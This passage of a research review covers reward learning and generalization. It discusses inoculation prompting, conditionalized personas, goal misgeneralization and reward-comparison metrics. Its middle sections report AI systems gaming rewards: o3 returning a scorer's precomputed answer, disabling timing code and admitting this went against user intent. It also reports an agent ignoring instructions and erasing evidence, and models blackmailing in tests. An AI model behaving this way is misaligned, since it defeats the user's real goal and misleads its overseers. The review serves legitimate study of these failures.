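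Several findings fit this account. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each prompt brought out the unwanted behavior before training. In four of five cases, prompts that brought it out more strongly tended to work better as inoculations, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The fifth model had not been trained to follow instructions, and none of the prompts made it cheat beforehand. Tan and colleagues taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. Afterwards, "You are Bob" worked about as well as an inoculation as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. A similar association between Alice and capital letters worked less well.

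The permission account doesn't easily explain why the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" was very effective, since the prompt doesn't say that the developer approves of insecure code or why anyone would want it. In a comment on the post *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the Wichers project wrote that the team's original theory was about matching the instructions to the behavior that training reinforces. The commenter now thought that the prompt makes the model behave worse than its training data, so that training no longer strengthens a cheating persona.

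Alternatively, the model may still learn the bad behavior but tie it to the training prompt, which Riché and Warncke call conditionalization. Their paper *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) shows that even a fixed, arbitrary prompt can keep a learned trait from appearing when the prompt is absent. Rewording the inoculation prompt from one example to the next weakens this effect, which helps good traits appear without the prompt but also brings back some of the bad ones.

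Conditionalization can't be the whole explanation, because irrelevant prompts generally worked much worse than relevant ones. Tan and colleagues' placebo, which closely resembled their effective prompt about insecure code but didn't mention the errors, failed to prevent misalignment. But conditionalization clearly happens. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model later gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question used the same formatting as those answers. They inoculated other models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models almost never gave that name without the prompt, but gave it nearly every time when the prompt was restored. Telling them never to adopt unexpected characters could also trigger the persona.

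Dubiński and colleagues then looked for conditions that weaken such triggers. They trained models to answer trivia questions wrongly, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers, and measured misalignment on unrelated questions when that prompt returned:

| Model | Training answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Written by another model | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Written by GPT-4.1 itself | 11.6% |
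| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by another model without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by another model after reasoning, with the reasoning deleted | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The same, with the reasoning included | 3.1% |

In Anthropic's experiment, models trained by reinforcement learning learned from their own attempts and reasoned before acting. Both features help, which may be why inoculation worked so well there. When MacDiarmid's team instead added permission to finished attempts and trained a model to copy them, misalignment returned, especially in tests of agents. Reasoning may help by giving an innocent motive for each wrong answer, such as the user having asked for one.

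Who chooses the behavior may also matter. Mallen, who worked on the Wichers paper, points out that general permission worked in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while copying needed quite specific prompts. A developer can write a specific prompt only if they know how the model will cheat.

### A belief that didn't change what the model learned

If a prompt that permits cheating works by changing what the model believes about cheating, a model that already holds the right belief shouldn't need the prompt. Jose and Stastny tested this by training Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents, including articles explaining that reward hacking helps developers find and fix loopholes. Afterwards, the model spoke favorably of reward hacking, defended this view when challenged, and judged its own cheating less harshly.

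They then trained it on the vulnerable coding tasks without the permission prompt, and it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a combined measure, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without documents or permission. The documents had caused some misalignment before the coding tasks, mainly in the blackmail test, but the model was still more misaligned than the others when that test was excluded.

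This counts against a simple version of the permission account, though not every version. The documents may have strengthened the existing link between cheating and misconduct more than they weakened it. In another experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents to create a new link in the model between reward hacking and judging actions by their consequences. This time, learning to cheat did make the model's moral reasoning more consequentialist. They conclude that documents can add an association more easily than override one, at least at this scale and with this model.

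The documents' failure also rules out the possibility that inoculated models stay aligned simply because they train less. A model that starts cheating early soon earns full reward on every attempt, after which training barely changes it. But the documents also made the model learn to cheat faster, and it still became more misaligned.

### Knowing what the user wants

A learner can understand someone's intent and not act on it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this in OpenAI's o3. METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked o3 to write a fast program for a calculation. Instead, o3's program found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed and returned it. The program also disabled a function that the scorer needed to measure the running time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no"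 every time.

On some other tasks, o3 consistently said that its exploits were what the user wanted, so not every case involved knowing disobedience. Cheating occurred in 0.7 percent of runs in one large set of tasks and was more than 43 times as common in another set, where the model could see the whole scoring function.

Telling o3 what the user wanted did little to stop it from cheating. METR tried several instructions on one task, with 20 runs for each. *MIRI's The State of Reward Hacking in AI (2026)* reports that o3 cheated in 16 runs with the original prompt and in 19 when told to use only methods the designer likely intended. The instruction didn't solve the problem, but a difference of three runs is too small to show that it made cheating more likely. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 runs. METR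 cautions that the model could probably tell the scenario was contrived.

Newer agents have behaved similarly. According to *Futurism's Rogue's Gallery*, METR found that an Anthropic agent exploited a loophole even though its instructions prohibited cheating and workarounds. An internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software and added code to erase the evidence.

METR's explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high reward, and that its tests resemble the environments where models learn to get high scores. The models received no reward for their scores in these tests, so their cheating was probably also a kind of transfer, in which they kept pursuing high scores as they had in training.

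The household robot of 2014 always planned around the intent it inferred, because its program planned for whichever task it calculated to be most likely. A language model may describe the user's intent correctly without acting on it, so showing that a model can identify an intent is not enough to show that it is an intent-inferring learner.

### Two ways to score the same answers

How a model represents a reward can also affect how well it generalizes, even when the ratings and the training objective are identical. Developers can use people's preferences between answers to train the usual kind of reward model, called an *explicit reward model*, or they can use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model itself to favor the preferred answers. The resulting language model contains an *implicit reward model*, because its probabilities also assign a score to every answer.

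Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compare the two. For a prompt x and an answer y, the scores are:

explicit: r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

implicit: r(x, y) = β · ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here h is the language model's internal representation of the prompt and answer, u is a list of learned weights, and β is a fixed scale. The trained model writes the answer with probability π, and before training it did so with probability π₀. Both kinds of model minimize the same loss, −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability.

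Both kinds of model can fit the ratings because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in each training pair. The loss doesn't determine the score of an answer that nobody rated, such as a paraphrase of the preferred one. An explicit model tends to give the paraphrase a similar score if the language model represents the two answers similarly. An implicit model's score depends more directly on the exact words, so training can raise the score of "You can cross the bridge" and leave the score of "The bridge is safe to use" unchanged, or even lower it.

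Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from six language models and tested how accurately they ranked new answers. The explicit models were more robust to paraphrased or translated answers. When the subject changed to math or programming, the implicit models did about as well or better. This qualifies the earlier finding in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) that implicit models consistently did worse.

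Razin and colleagues show that implicit models can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them, although some researchers had suggested that these models do worse because they must learn both. An implicit model can score every correct answer at least δ higher than any incorrect one while multiplying the total probability of correct answers by no more than exp(δ/β). If δ equals β, that limit is about 2.7. A model that wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts could then recognize correct answers perfectly and still write them fewer than three times in a billion.

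They confirmed this with a puzzle whose solution is a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit model identified the correct route in 99.3 percent of new pairs, and the explicit model did so in 98.0 percent. Yet the implicit model never produced a correct route itself. It lacked the ability to do so, whereas o3 could recognize the intended behavior but chose a different strategy.

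Neither kind of reward model is designed to explain why a person preferred an answer. Like the reward models that learned the wrong features from accurate comparisons, they show that fitting the feedback only partly determines how a model generalizes. Razin and colleagues measured how well the models ranked answers, which doesn't directly show how a policy trained on those rankings would behave.

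### Training on reasons

When feedback doesn't settle how a model should behave, developers can try teaching it the reasons for the behavior they want. *Teaching Claude Why*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, compares this with training only on examples of approved behavior and finds that the examples alone were often insufficient. The methods that worked best taught Claude to explain why some actions were better than others, or trained it on richer descriptions of its intended character.

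*Clauday's Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the study, reports results from a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail. Training on good responses reduced the blackmail rate from 22 to 15 percent. Training on the same responses with the ethical deliberation included reduced it to 3 percent. A set of conversations in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as a set about 28 times as large that imitated the test scenarios.

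The advice conversations are the better evidence of transfer, because they looked nothing like the test. Anthropic also found that some training reduced misconduct on the tests it targeted without improving the results of separate automated audits. Such training makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and stories about admirable AIs did improve alignment, although they too were very different from the tests. But the deliberation in the blackmail experiment may have given the model practice in thinking before acting as well as reasons, and that practice could reduce blackmail even if the particular reasons didn't matter.

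Another experiment separates the content of an explanation from the amount of thinking. In *Model spec midtraining*, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on documents about the models' intended values. One model's documents attributed its cheese preferences to affordability, while the other's attributed them to pro-American values. Both models then learned from the same examples of cheese preferences. Anthropic's account of the study reports that each model generalized toward the value its documents had taught.

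The cheese examples fit both values equally well. The documents guided each model toward one explanation, much as prior beliefs guide a learner that infers intent. *The Decoder's AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that models trained this way also followed the intended values significantly better in situations the training had not covered.

These experiments used examples of good behavior rather than a reward that could also be earned by cheating. The effect of such documents also may not last. Jose and Stastny cite work at OpenAI by Korbak and colleagues (2026), who found that the benefits of training on documents about alignment often disappeared after further training and didn't extend to more realistic tests.

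## How generalization should be measured

Researchers have measured generalization by success rates, points, rule violations, actions saved, and accuracy on new comparisons, so their results are hard to compare. Few of the experiments gave both learners the same resources. A fair test has to specify what counts as success, which settings count as new, and what resources each learner may bring into those settings.

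### Scoring by the intended objective

Experimenters should score learners by the teacher's intended objective, which Knox and Stone call the task objective, not by the feedback the learners collect. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner scored their learners on 100 held-out episodes by the reward the caregiver would have given, not by the learners' internal reward. When the teachers are human, experimenters can know the intended objective by assigning it themselves, as Knox and Stone did.

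The scores also need a common scale, because a changed environment may offer less reward even to a perfect learner. *Normalized regret* provides one:

normalized regret = [J(best) − J(learner)] / [J(best) − J(worst)]

J(learner) is the learner's expected discounted reward under the intended objective. J(best) and J(worst) are the highest and lowest values of J that any policy could achieve in the same environment. A regret of 0 is the best possible result and 1 is the worst. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) argues for dividing by this range because the size of a loss is hard to interpret without knowing the largest possible loss.

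In the house, a robot that goes from the hall to the kitchen by the porch earns 0.81. The best route earns 0.9 and never arriving earns 0, so the robot's regret is 0.1. If someone locks the door between the corridor and the kitchen, the porch route becomes the best one. The robot still earns 0.81, so its regret is now 0. A robot that waits at the locked door earns 0 and has a regret of 1.

Even with a common scale, two reasonable measures can rank learners differently:

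| Learner | Regret in training | Regret at test | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

B has the smaller gap between training and test, but A does better at test, so A is the better choice for the new setting. The gap measures how much performance depends on familiar conditions, but a learner can also have a small gap because it did badly in training. A robot that never moves, for example, has a regret of 1 in both settings and a gap of 0. Researchers should therefore report training regret, test regret and the gap. The gap is easiest to interpret when the learners did equally well in training, as two of Fu and colleagues' reward learners did before they were tested in new houses.

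### Lost competence or a wrong goal

A learner with high regret at test may have lost its skills, or it may be using them to pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call the first a capability failure and the second *goal misgeneralization*. They demonstrated the difference with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and avoids monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

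An agent that died or got stuck counted as a capability failure, while one that reached the end without the coin counted as having misgeneralized. In a much smaller grid, the difference could be calculated by comparing how likely a path was if the agent was heading for some square and if it was following an arbitrary policy. A path to the goal's old location was about 8 million times as likely if the agent had a goal. When an agent got stuck after its starting point changed, the same calculation gave only a 7 percent chance that it was pursuing any goal. This method requires a list of possible goals and soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

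A success rate alone would not have shown whether the agent in CoinRun was seeking the coin, because an agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. In their paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, and a program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 percent. The researchers attribute the difference to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

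They then tested an algorithm from their company, Aligned AI. It compared training levels with images from 50 test levels and produced two possible goals: reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. After a person chose the coin, the agent practiced on test levels for 100,000 steps and succeeded in 71.70 percent. A version that pursued the average of the two goals, without asking anyone, succeeded in 65.42 percent. This suggests that considering several explanations of a reward can help, but the standard agent did not practice on the test levels, so practice could explain part of the gain.

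Variety in training can also separate the goals. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level could find them anywhere.

Small amounts of variety in training aren't always enough to prevent a learner from generalizing wrongly. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was nearly always in the same corner of a maze. The mouse kept going to the corner until about 10 percent of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. A task with keys and chests needed about the same share, while a third task needed only 1 percent.

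A high training score doesn't show that a learner has the right goal. Suppose a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze, the best return on every level is 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in one level in 100. A mouse that ignores the cheese and always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, which is easy to mistake for ordinary imperfection. Researchers should therefore report results separately for settings where the likely goals lead to different behavior.

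Researchers can search for such settings by looking for high regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on levels that an adversary chose for their high regret. The strongest version of the adversary was given the best possible score on each level and could edit levels. Training with it prevented misgeneralization even when only one original level in 100,000 separated the goals. But when the adversary had to estimate the best score from experience, the method did worse than ordinary training on the keys-and-chests task.

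A learner's own value estimates are an unreliable guide to its goal. The CoinRun agent had one network that chose moves and another, the critic, that estimated the value of each situation. In 950 images, the critic gave high values near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place its critic valued most.

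Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured agents' goals by their behavior. They trained 108 agents to reach objects in mazes, then recorded which object each agent reached first in each of 276 pairs. From these choices they estimated a score for each object, using the same formula used to train reward models on preferences. The scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of held-out pairs, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences even between objects they had never trained on. Preferences learned in a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different goal. Two learners with the same recent training may therefore generalize differently because of what they learned earlier.

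The CoinRun agents learned from a correct reward, without a teacher. An intent-inferring learner given the same levels would also find "reach the coin" and "reach the end" equally good explanations. Researchers can find the source of its error by replacing its inferred goal with the true one and changing nothing else. Any regret that remains comes from flaws in planning or in knowledge of the environment, and the reduction in regret is the amount the wrong goal caused.

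### Comparing reward functions directly

When a learner has an explicit reward function, researchers can compare it with the true one before training a policy. Good behavior in one environment is weak evidence that the learned reward function is correct. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C. An agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B will go to A, as the user wants. If A becomes unreachable, it will go to C, the user's least preferred state.

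Subtracting one reward function from the other doesn't work either, because very different numbers can lead to the same behavior. Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes the effect of any potential-based term:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters inside the average, E, stand for randomly drawn states and actions. If a potential makes it more rewarding to enter a state, it also makes it less rewarding to leave, and the added terms cancel both effects. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions and turns it into a distance:

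D = √[(1 − ρ) / 2]

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for exact opposites. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) confirms that it is unaffected by scale, constant shifts and potential-based terms. These differences don't affect which policies are best.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the EPIC distance limits the regret of an optimal policy, even in an environment with different dynamics:

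regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

This regret is not normalized. ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K is large if the best policies often make transitions that are rare in the sample. If γ is 0.99 and K is 10, a distance of 0.001 still allows a regret of up to 16 times the typical reward.

To show what a poor sample can miss, they designed a reward called Mirage. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the wrong side of a wall, where it pays more than the real goal. The table compares it with two learned rewards in a maze whose wall moves between training and test. Higher returns, those closer to zero, are better:

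| Reward | Distance, sample from random moves | Distance, random and expert moves | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Random moves rarely reached the false goal, so Mirage looked closer to the true reward than the reward learned from preferences did. But a policy trained on Mirage would be rewarded for reaching the false goal. Adding expert moves exposed the error because the expert got past the wall, and the random moves that followed strayed from the expert's path.

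The third row also qualifies Fu, Luo and Levine's success in this maze. Gleave and colleagues used the same method, and its state-only reward failed to train a good policy even before the wall moved. The policy learned alongside the reward did well in that original maze, with a return of −5.4.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticizes EPIC for evaluating learned rewards on transitions unlike those in the training data, where the learned values are inaccurate. Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC puts no fixed limit on normalized regret. A reward function can contain large numbers even if all policies earn nearly the same total, so a loss that is small relative to those numbers may be most of what a learner could have gained.

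Skalse and colleagues' alternative is a family of measures called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). A STARC measure also removes potential-based terms and scale, and it is unaffected by how a reward varies with the outcome of an action, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. The distance between two rewards is 0 exactly when they rank all policies in the same order in a given environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that the worst-case normalized regret has upper and lower limits proportional to this distance. In 49,152 comparisons in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for a standard STARC measure and 0.778 for EPIC.

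A STARC distance compares two rewards in a given environment, so a low distance there doesn't guarantee transfer. The robot that recovered an expert's advantages as rewards would have a distance of 0 in the original house, because its rewards rank every policy correctly there. Once someone locks the kitchen door, the same rewards keep it waiting in the corridor, so researchers must recompute the distance with the new dynamics. In large environments they also have to estimate the distance, and the estimates can have large errors. In a simulated arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, when the correct value was 0. Their estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.71, so the estimates were more useful for ranking rewards than for certifying one as safe.

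Both measures need the true reward, or a good substitute, and can't assess a learner that has only a policy. They also can't show whether a learner will find the best policy under its own reward.

### Do reward-model benchmarks predict behavior?

Developers of language models usually test a reward model by counting how often it prefers the best of several answers. They may then use it to choose among a language model's answers (*best-of-N*) or to train the language model itself. Training is the harder test, because the language model can move toward answers unlike any in the benchmark.

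Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that scores on their benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, closely tracked best-of-N results. The scores were also useful for choosing a reward model for training, but the highest-scoring one did not always produce the best policy. Results could get much worse if the reward model and the policy came from different families of language models.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *R-Align* how badly such scores can mislead. They compared two reward models that write an explanation before choosing an answer. The two scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. They then used each reward model to train the same language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the language model kept improving in only one of them. In the other, its average performance collapsed.

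The reward model behind the collapse often chose the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, a model might prefer a comforting reply to someone upset about a failed presentation because the reply uses bullet points. On one benchmark, 59 percent of the harmful reward model's correct choices had unsound explanations, compared with 40 percent for the other. These percentages depend on the judgment of a separate language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which prepared the reference explanations and judged whether the reward models' explanations matched them. Training a reward model on reasons as well as choices reduced such errors and led to better policies.

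*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) measured how well benchmarks for individual users' preferences predict the ranking of policies trained with PPO. The rank correlations were 0.03 and 0.14 for two older benchmarks and 0.37 for the new one, where 1 is perfect agreement. All the reported rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if only six reward models were ranked, so even the improvement to 0.37 is weak evidence.

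Evaluators should train a policy and measure its regret, even when a learner predicts unseen comparisons accurately or an inferring learner assigns a high probability to the right goal on held-out feedback.

### What the learners must have in common

Six differences can look like an advantage of inference, or hide one:

- Feedback must be equal in amount and kind, and it shouldn't all come from people who were teaching only one of the learners.
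- Both learners need the same knowledge of the dynamics, including any map.
- Prior knowledge of the possible tasks should match, so that a short list of tasks doesn't favor one learner.
- Planning effort should be the same.
- Caution should be equal too. In Lavaland, only the inferring learner had it.
- Further training at test should be absent or equal.

Brown and Young's results add earlier training to this list. The main experiments each leave at least one important comparison open:

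| Kind of transfer | Experiment | Baseline | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ho and colleagues' virtual dog | Four reward maximizers | Any held-out setting |
| Unvisited states | Knox and Stone's frog, new starting cells | Lower discount factors | Equal earlier exposure to the test cells |
| Changed environment | Knox and Stone's frog, blocked route | Other discount factors | A goal-inferring learner with the same map |
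| Changed environment | Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's grid with more blocks | Frozen policy and practice with the real reward | Equal practice for every learner |
| Changed environment | Bahdanau and colleagues' immovable squares | The policy before practice | Practice with the true reward |
| Changed environment | Fu, Luo and Levine's disabled ant | A copied policy | Equal practice with the disabled body |
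| Changed environment | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' Lavaland | A literal maximizer | A cautious maximizer |
| New task and environment | MacGlashan and colleagues' household robot | None | A maximizer with the same lessons and task list |
| New task and environment | Fu and colleagues' spoken-style commands | Copied policy and imitation reward | Equal access to the map for the copied policy |
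| New task | Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant | PPO and imitators | A learner trained on people's ratings |
| New task | Jose and Stastny's permission to cheat | The same reward without permission | A learner that acts on inferred intent |
| Absent teacher | Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's departing caregiver | A learner that kept training without social reward | A frozen policy |

### An experiment that could decide the question

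A decisive experiment would vary the learner, the kind of transfer and the accuracy of the teacher model, and hold everything else constant. People could use praise, punishment and silence to teach a robot an assigned errand in simulated houses. The houses should be small enough for researchers to compute the best and worst possible results exactly.

Four learners would be enough. One maximizer would ignore future feedback, and another would plan far ahead using predicted feedback, with the robot returning to the start after each success, as the frog did. One inferring learner would estimate the correct action in each state, and another would estimate the goal. All four would have the same map and computing time. To give them equal knowledge of possible tasks, the researchers could use one task list both to set the goal-inferrer's initial beliefs and to pretrain the other three on simulated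 feedback. Some assigned errands should fall outside that list. The researchers would also test each learner with and without the same penalty for unfamiliar terrain.

The researchers would first fit the teacher model to one group of people, then recruit a separate group to teach. They could introduce graded errors by moving the model's silence rates step by step toward their opposites. Suppose the first group stays silent after 10 percent of right moves and 90 percent of wrong ones:

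| Version of the teacher model | Silence after a right move | Silence after a wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 10% | 90% |
| Mild error | 30% | 70% |
| Silence carries no information | 50% | 50% |
| Misleading | 70% | 30% |
| Reversed | 90% | 10% |

Even the fitted version will be wrong about some new teachers, so the researchers should measure how badly each version predicts the second group's real reactions and plot regret against that error. They could run similar series for other mistakes, such as wrong assumptions about how far ahead teachers look.

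The teaching would have two parts. In one, people would react to the same prepared set of robot moves, and every learner would receive the same recordings of those reactions, which would isolate the effect of interpretation. In the other, the researchers would randomly assign people to teach a learner live, with a fixed limit on the number of reactions, to test whether people adapt to a learner enough to change the result.

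After training, the researchers would test copies of each learner in all four kinds of transfer. For unvisited states, a changed environment and an absent teacher, they would first test frozen copies, then let other copies practice for equal lengths of time without new human feedback. The absent-teacher test would also include copies that keep learning from silence. Every learner would get the same short series of new reactions for a new task. At least half of the changed houses should make it possible to tell apart likely explanations of the lessons, such as wanting the kitchen and disliking the yard. The main score would be normalized regret under the assigned errand, averaged separately for each teacher.

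If inferring intent improves generalization, the goal-inferring learner should have lower regret than the far-sighted maximizer in changed houses when its teacher model is accurate, and its lead should shrink as the model gets worse. The point where their regret is equal would show how misspecified the model can be before the advantage disappears. If the two learners do equally well even with the fitted model, the earlier gains probably came from maps and planning. If the inferring learner stays ahead with silence reversed, its lead can't depend on reading silence correctly, and researchers should next examine what praise, punishment and the task list contributed.
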